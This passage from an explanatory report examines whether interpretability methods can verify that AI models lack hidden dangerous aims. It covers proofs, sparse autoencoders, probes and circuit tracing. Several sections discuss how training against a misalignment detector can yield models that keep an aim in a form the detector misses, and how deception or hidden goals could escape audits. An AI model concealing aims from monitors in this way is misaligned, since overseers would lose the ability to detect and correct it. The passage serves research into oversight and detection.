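The last two proofs are about the same length, but the one that uses more knowledge of the model proves twice as much. Proofs can therefore test explanations as well as models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

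**Why small errors defeat the proof**

Every explanation leaves something out, and Gross and colleagues call the parts in which they found no pattern "structureless noise". In their models this noise was small and mostly harmless, but a prover who can't explain why it is harmless has to assume that it combines in the worst possible way. When the researchers approximated four matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which was too loose for the proof to establish anything useful.

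More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound on the error after layer L:

error(L) ≤ K × error(L−1) + δ

Here K is the most that a layer can enlarge a difference in its input, and δ is the new error the explanation adds at that layer. Suppose K is 2 and δ is 0.01. After one layer the error is at most 0.01, but after 20 layers the bound is about 10,500. The real error might still be tiny, because errors often cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

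Later work has automated parts of the method without solving this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared across layers, so researchers don't have to write each model's proof by hand. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole network.

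Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove only a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the activations it reconstructs when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Special training cut the proved limit by about 90 per cent at one layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to survive the substitutions, partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to them. Their verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

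Besides being hard to scale, these proofs need a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but unavailable for "has no dangerous hidden aim". They also concern average performance, so a proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy on 16.8 million sequences allows about 787,000 failures without showing where they are. Olah hopes to be able to claim that a model will never lie, which would need a proof with no exceptions.

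### Detecting a bad aim and removing it

Yudkowsky's item 26 is right that catching a dangerous plan doesn't supply a safe system, but a fairly good detector of dangerous aims could still help developers look for a remedy. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that they could try different ways of preventing or removing misalignment and use the detector to see which work.

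How they use it matters, because of the selection effect in item 27. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers penalise a model during training whenever the detector responds to its activations.
2. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the penalty.
3. The penalty falls if the model loses the unwanted aim. It also falls if the model keeps the aim in a form that the detector misses.
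4. The detector responds to neither result, so it gives training no reason to prefer the model without the aim.
5. The finished model passes the test, but a pass is now weaker evidence that the aim has gone.

The model doesn't have to intend any of this. Only experiments can measure how often training hides an aim instead of removing it. The frequency depends on which change is easier for training to reach and whether the aim helps the model with its other tasks.

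**Keeping the detector out of training**

The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* replies that developers can use the detector only after training and discard any model that fails. It assumes that 10 per cent of training methods produce an aligned model, and that the detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones.

If 100 of 1,000 models are aligned, and 90 of those pass along with 90 of the 900 misaligned models, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If developers had trained against the detector and the misaligned models had learned to evade it instead of becoming aligned, the chance would have stayed at about 10 per cent.

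The benefit depends on the assumptions. If only 1 per cent of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2 per cent. Waiting for a pass is also expensive, because in the example above only 18 per cent of models pass, so developers would train between five and six on average to get one that does. They may also learn from each failure which methods score well. If they use this to choose the next method, they are selecting for passing the test, though much less strongly than gradient descent does.

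A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on a test may ruin it as evidence but still raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested, especially early on, when the model is too weak to evade the test and its values are still forming. If such training raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developers would do better than with the held-out test, even if every model then passed, but they would have lost their means of checking that the share had risen.

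The reply also points out that different training methods aren't independent attempts. The same community devises them and they share the same flaws, so a series of failures is evidence that the next method will fail too.

### Presence and absence

One clear example is enough to show that a model contains a certain kind of mechanism, but showing that it contains none requires checking everywhere such a mechanism could be.

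He and colleagues measured this difference by counting interventions. To certify that a small set of attention heads was enough for a task, they needed one set that worked, which took as few as 32 interventions for some claims. Certifying that no smaller set was enough required ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Their largest collection of pairs, 165,600, corresponds to 576 heads, which can form about 31.7 million groups of three.

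They at least had a complete list of heads to work through, whereas nobody has a list of all the forms a hidden aim might take. Sparse autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained. High average coverage is less reassuring than it seems, because an explanation can omit a mechanism that is active on one input in a million and still be almost perfect on average.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, asks whether people would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before they could rule out deception. A commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and would not have to prove that the rest was harmless.

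Another commenter agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations cover at most about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts they address. Someone else warned that the part people think they understand could still carry hidden information, such as in the exact strength of a feature, and that many rules that make sense separately might combine in unexpected ways.

A search that finds no hidden aim still lowers the probability that one exists. The size of the drop depends on how often the same search finds aims that researchers have planted.

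## Sparse autoencoders: millions of features, tested against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the largest attempt to produce the list of features with which Elhage and colleagues hoped to rule out dangerous mechanisms. Researchers train an SAE, a much simpler network, on the activations of the model they are studying. The SAE rewrites each activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain, so in principle the method could find an aim that nobody thought to look for.

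### How the method works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point in the network, often the residual stream at a particular layer. Each record is a list of numbers, x.

The **encoder** has a row of weights w(i) and a bias b(i) for every feature. It calculates how active each feature is, and sets negative results to zero:

f(i) = max(0, w(i)·x + b(i))

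The **decoder** has a direction d(i), of length 1, for every feature. These directions are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a constant c, to rebuild the original list:

x̂ = c + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × [f(1) + f(2) + …]

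The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the SAE from setting every feature to zero. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

Researchers hope that the lowest-loss description of an activation will also be one that people can understand, but the loss doesn't measure this, so they have to check it afterwards.

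**Example: an SAE for three concepts in two neurons**

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions, 120 degrees apart, in which the two neurons store "Paris", "rust" and "violin". Its encoder has a bias of −0.05 for each feature, and λ is 0.1. When only rust is active, the encoder gives 0.95 for rust and zero for the other two. The decoder multiplies the rust direction by 0.95 and gets nearly the original values.

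| Active concepts | Neuron values | Features (Paris, rust, violin) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rust | −0.50, 0.87 | 0, 0.95, 0 | −0.48, 0.82 | 0.0025 | 0.095 |
| Paris and rust | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.23, 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value for rust is 0.95 instead of 1 because the lower value reduces the penalty by 0.005 and increases the error by only 0.0025. Researchers call this shrinkage. Some newer SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features for each token, a design called TopK.

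The penalty is also why training favours these directions over the neurons themselves. A dictionary with entries for "neuron 1 down" and "neuron 2 up" could rebuild rust perfectly, but it would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A single rust feature needs an activation of only 1.

The last row of the table shows a perfect reconstruction that misses all three concepts. Paris and rust would also be hard to separate if they always appeared together, because one entry pointing between them would incur half the penalty of two separate entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. A hidden aim that was always active alongside some harmless concept could therefore go unnoticed within that concept's entry.

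### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

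In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

Many of the features they found were abstract, and some passed causal tests. One responded to errors in computer code. When the researchers gave Claude a program with a misspelled variable and set this feature to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output of the correct program. Another responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced this feature on, Claude predicted that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3, and its explanation was that the function added its inputs. Although the researchers had trained the SAEs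 only on text, features also responded to images of the things they responded to in text. For 82 per cent of a sample of features, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of the sampled features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

The dictionaries also contained features related to deception and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into this, since a model may represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

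**How complete the list was**

About 12 million features in the largest dictionary activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Amodei's figure of over 30 million includes the 65 per cent that never did. Some of the active features divide up a single concept. San Francisco, for example, had one feature in the smallest dictionary and eleven in the largest.

Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a billion, 12 million features would cover about 1.2 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the total, but thought it was probably orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude took.

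Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The missing concepts tended to be rare. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the training text was roughly one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working features for an even chance of getting its own.

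A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together specify New York City. But an auditor reading the list of features would have to know which combination to look for.

**What the reconstruction of GPT-4 lost**

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team used the TopK design and took measures to keep features in use, and only 7 per cent were dead.

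They then replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

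Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. An SAE that raises the error to 2.18 has recovered 98.2 per cent of the difference. But reducing a large model's error from 2.18 to 2.0 by ordinary training can take an enormous amount of computing power.

A bigger dictionary may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues fit their results better when they assumed that some error would remain at any dictionary size. They suggest that activations may contain noise or structure that SAEs don't capture.

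### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who writes about interpretability from an engineer's point of view, made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would and wouldn't do. Anthropic published the Claude results sixteen days later. Casper gave a probability of 99 per cent to his safest prediction, that people would look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they seemed coherent.

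Casper posted *EIS XIII* (2024) the day the paper came out. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but concluded that it "underperformed my expectations". He had begun to worry that "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look responsible, explained Anthropic's recent interpretability research better than practical safety work did.

A user of the prediction market Manifold judged that the first three items on the list had clearly happened and the other seven had not. The user asked, in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question closed in June 2025 with the answer no. By then, several groups had compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

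### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on two layers each of two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels that an automatic system had given to SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The evaluation examples included difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

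In the detection task, each method scored texts for the presence of the concept. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method that fails completely on one of them gets zero.

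| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learning one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
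| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

SAE features were far behind simpler methods at detecting concepts, even though the concepts came from the features' own labels. Using training examples to choose the features closed most of the gap, but only brought them level with counting words, which requires no access to the model. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the concept appeared in about 1 per cent of texts, which is closer to the conditions for a safety monitor, since it would look for something rare.

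Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reliably indicates a concept may be a poor way to control it.

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic labels, which often describe specific words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) support this explanation. When they used labelled data to select and relabel the features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This is an improvement, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. Their method also requires labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they can be trained without it.

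### Probes built from features

A probe normally learns from raw activations, but it could learn from an SAE's features instead. One hope is that this ready-made set of concepts would help when good training data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another.

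For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They then tested whether adding this method to five ordinary ones improved results, choosing whichever method did best on a validation set and scoring it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one with the best test score, and treating a lucky result as evidence that the method is better.

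With plenty of balanced data, someone choosing a probe for each dataset would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option would have made their results slightly worse on average. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, they didn't help with mislabelled data and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

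A feature that an automatic system had labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. Some features in Claude's dictionaries did work across languages, but the label didn't show that this one would miss the French phrase. A monitor that relied on a feature labelled "deception" could similarly miss some kinds of deception.

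Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why their own results differed. When every method used only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When SAE probes used the whole text, they won on 19.6 per cent, but this fell to 8.7 per cent once ordinary probes used the whole text too. "We were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs," the researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They said the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

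**Detecting harmful requests**

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent from users, including in prompts with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks left out of training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

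An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the SAE's poor performance came from information lost in reconstruction. On the new prompts, a probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower in AUROC than one trained on the originals. But Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE would have outperformed simpler methods, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

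The probe's success also matters for verification, because researchers may not need a dictionary to detect a behaviour they fear if they can collect good examples of it. But good examples of a hidden aim are hard to get.

### Whether the features belong to the model

SAEs might do badly on practical tasks and still accurately describe what a model represents. Researchers usually judge this with automatic explanations and scores like those OpenAI tried on GPT-2's neurons. These scores can be misleading, as with a feature Gao and colleagues mention that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly because the method gave little weight to false alarms.

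*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated interpretability scores fail to separate trained networks from networks whose weights are still random. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in its input, and this may be enough to produce features that look meaningful. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the model learned or uses the concept a feature appears to represent.

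Another approach is to create data from known features and see whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent. A reconstruction of that quality can therefore come from a dictionary that is mostly wrong, but the two sets of data are too different to show that Claude's dictionaries were equally poor.

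If SAEs found a model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, which reconstruct better than SAEs with the older penalty, were less consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) similarly argued that the way a dictionary functions does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

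Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. This counts against using SAE features as the fundamental units that Olah and his colleagues proposed in 2020. It doesn't refute the proposal, since such units might exist without SAEs finding them. The more immediate problem is for auditors, because an SAE might contain no feature for a dangerous aim even though a second SAE for the same model does.

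### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of the practical tests above start with a known concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is the wrong way to test SAEs. It accepts that they may be worse at acting on known concepts, but recommends them for finding unknown ones, such as an unsuspected concept that biases a model's decisions. A probe can't find unknown concepts directly, because somebody has to choose its concept first.

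Templeton and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when people choose in advance what to look for. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello assumed it would record whether each square held a black or a white piece, but it recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. An SAE would not have started from that assumption. Templeton and colleagues were also surprised by one of their own results, when a feature for internal conflict became active in an experiment on deception.

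Some evidence also comes from practice. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before training, which also helped the ordinary probe that later beat the SAE. They weren't sure they would have noticed the fault without the SAE.

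Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind, then found they could have made both without an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature for full stops led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with one. An ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, also responded most to punctuation. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both methods found mislabelled sentences. But a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the examples that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled.

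The case for using SAEs is therefore stronger for discovery than for detection, but most of this evidence concerns faults in datasets. Finding an odd pattern of punctuation is very different from finding a goal that a model has an incentive to conceal. The ordinary probes in these examples also learned from labelled data, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't have. For verification, the most important comparison is between SAEs and other methods of searching a model for an unknown goal.

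### What SAEs are used for in 2026

Nobody has a dictionary that completely inventories a frontier model's features. Researchers use SAEs for narrower jobs, most often for exploration. When a model behaves strangely, a developer can look at which features were active, form a hypothesis, and test it by steering or with a purpose-built probe. Exploration can still be useful when features are missing or badly labelled, as long as someone checks the result.

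SAEs also help people compare models and study data. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on each word's contextual representation combined with the probabilities that language models assigned to the word. The resulting features identify specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another. In neuroscience, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, to make the transformer's internal representations easier to interpret.

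Attribution graphs, another interpretability tool, are also built from dictionaries of features, and they trace how the features affect one another. Anthropic has included SAE findings in the system cards (safety reports) that accompany its models.

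## Circuits: mechanisms traced in small and large networks

A dictionary of features lists concepts that a network may represent, but doesn't show how the network gets from one concept to the next. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They have traced circuits in networks ranging from a single layer to a commercial language model. In each case it matters how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, because even if the explanation is correct, the unexplained part of the computation may work differently.

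### Modular addition in a one-layer network

The fullest explanation is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its task was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 20 should give 7.

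The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

**The algorithm**

The network places each number a from 0 to 112 on a circle at the angle w × a, where w is 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.

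Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and MLP parts do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The highest score therefore goes to the c that equals the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, which the network finds without doing any division.

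**Example: 5 + 4 on a circle of seven numbers**

With seven numbers and k = 1, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2, the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

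| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its nearest rivals by 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60, because the candidates that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Extra frequencies matter much more on a circle of 113 numbers, where any single frequency gives the runner-up a score of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

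**The tests**

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by looking for repeating patterns in the weights and activations. They then checked the explanation by replacing parts of the network with it.

A simple formula in one frequency captured more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output seriously harmed its performance, but removing any other frequency did not. The researchers also tested the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the algorithm uses, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

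The network's error was already tiny, so the improvements mean little in practice. More importantly, the researchers could remove nearly everything outside their explanation without harming the network's performance. The five-frequency formula also accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores over all 12,769 possible input pairs. This check leaves no untested input that could trigger some other behaviour, but it isn't possible for larger networks.

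Knowing the algorithm let the researchers watch it form between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested only the network's answers would have missed the new ability for most of the time it was forming.

**Other networks, other algorithms**

The explanation doesn't automatically apply to similar networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named the method above Clock and found that networks with a similar structure often learn a different one, called Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm,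 which would partly restore support for the idea that similar circuits form in different networks.

Modular multiplication seemed much messier, since networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. When the researcher arranged the numbers by their exponents, the network again used a few clean frequencies. A network may therefore look unreadable because nobody has yet found the right analysis, and such a network is hard to distinguish from one that has no simple algorithm.

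### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task it was not specifically trained for. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

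The researchers measured this preference as a difference in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

To find the parts responsible, they took what one head sent to a chosen later component and replaced it with what the same head sent when the sentence had three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell, that connection mattered. They started at the output and worked backwards until they had 26 heads in seven classes. The main steps are:

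1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Two further heads push against the right answer, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident.

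**How much the circuit explains**

When Wang and colleagues fixed the attention heads outside the circuit at their average values, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name. They left the MLPs running, and the model couldn't do the task without them. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads do but leaves much of the rest of the network unexplained.

The 87 per cent figure also obscures some backup components. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over the copying. So an auditor who removes a suspicious component and sees no change can't conclude that the component was inactive.

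A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. They still behaved alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a class at a time. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference. The researchers couldn't interpret most of these sets. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had scored about as well on the basic test, so that test is a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete.

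Understanding the circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while an extra mention of John didn't raise it. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

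**Later corrections**

Other researchers have used this circuit as a test case, and the 87 per cent figure holds only with qualifications. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that such scores depend heavily on how the experimenter disables the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by switching off whole heads.

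Another weakness was that evaluations averaged over many inputs, which can hide large individual failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which the circuit's output differed most from the full model's, and found large differences even on sentences from the original task. Romantic contexts caused some of the failures, while others had no visible pattern.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that GPT-2 small reuses the same attention heads, with a few added connections, on sentences where both names repeat. The original analysis by Wang and colleagues didn't cover such sentences, so the heads' roles seem more general than it had shown.

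On the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that adding connections to a standard model's circuit helps little once agreement reaches 85 to 90 per cent, and that getting close to full agreement takes a much larger circuit. Much of the complexity may therefore lie in the behaviour that a simple explanation leaves out.

### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

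An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, which makes it an awkward unit for explaining a large model. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that builds circuits from features instead and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced which others and by how much.

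**The replacement model**

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues began by training transcoders to replace the model's MLPs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so a transcoder's features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version they used, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A concept that several layers pass along then appears once instead of as a chain of near-copies. If the real model does compute in repeated steps, however, the graph hides them.

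Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out easy predictions, where the two would probably agree more often, and predictions that the original got wrong. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features but a higher reconstruction error, at 21.7 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent for the small model's replacement.

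**From a prompt to a graph**

A substitute whose output differs so often from the original's can't be trusted to explain the original, so Ameisen and colleagues patch it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The patched version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it does so by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

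With the attention patterns fixed, the strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. A feature's incoming links add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the researchers decide which to keep by calculating how much each feature affects the output along every possible path.

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 30 per cent from a "Texas" feature and 10 per cent from an error node. If "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas", then the total influence of "Texas" is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.60, twice the influence of its direct link.

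Pruning removes the nodes and links with little influence. The default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they strengthen or suppress these groups in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

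**Dallas, Texas, Austin**

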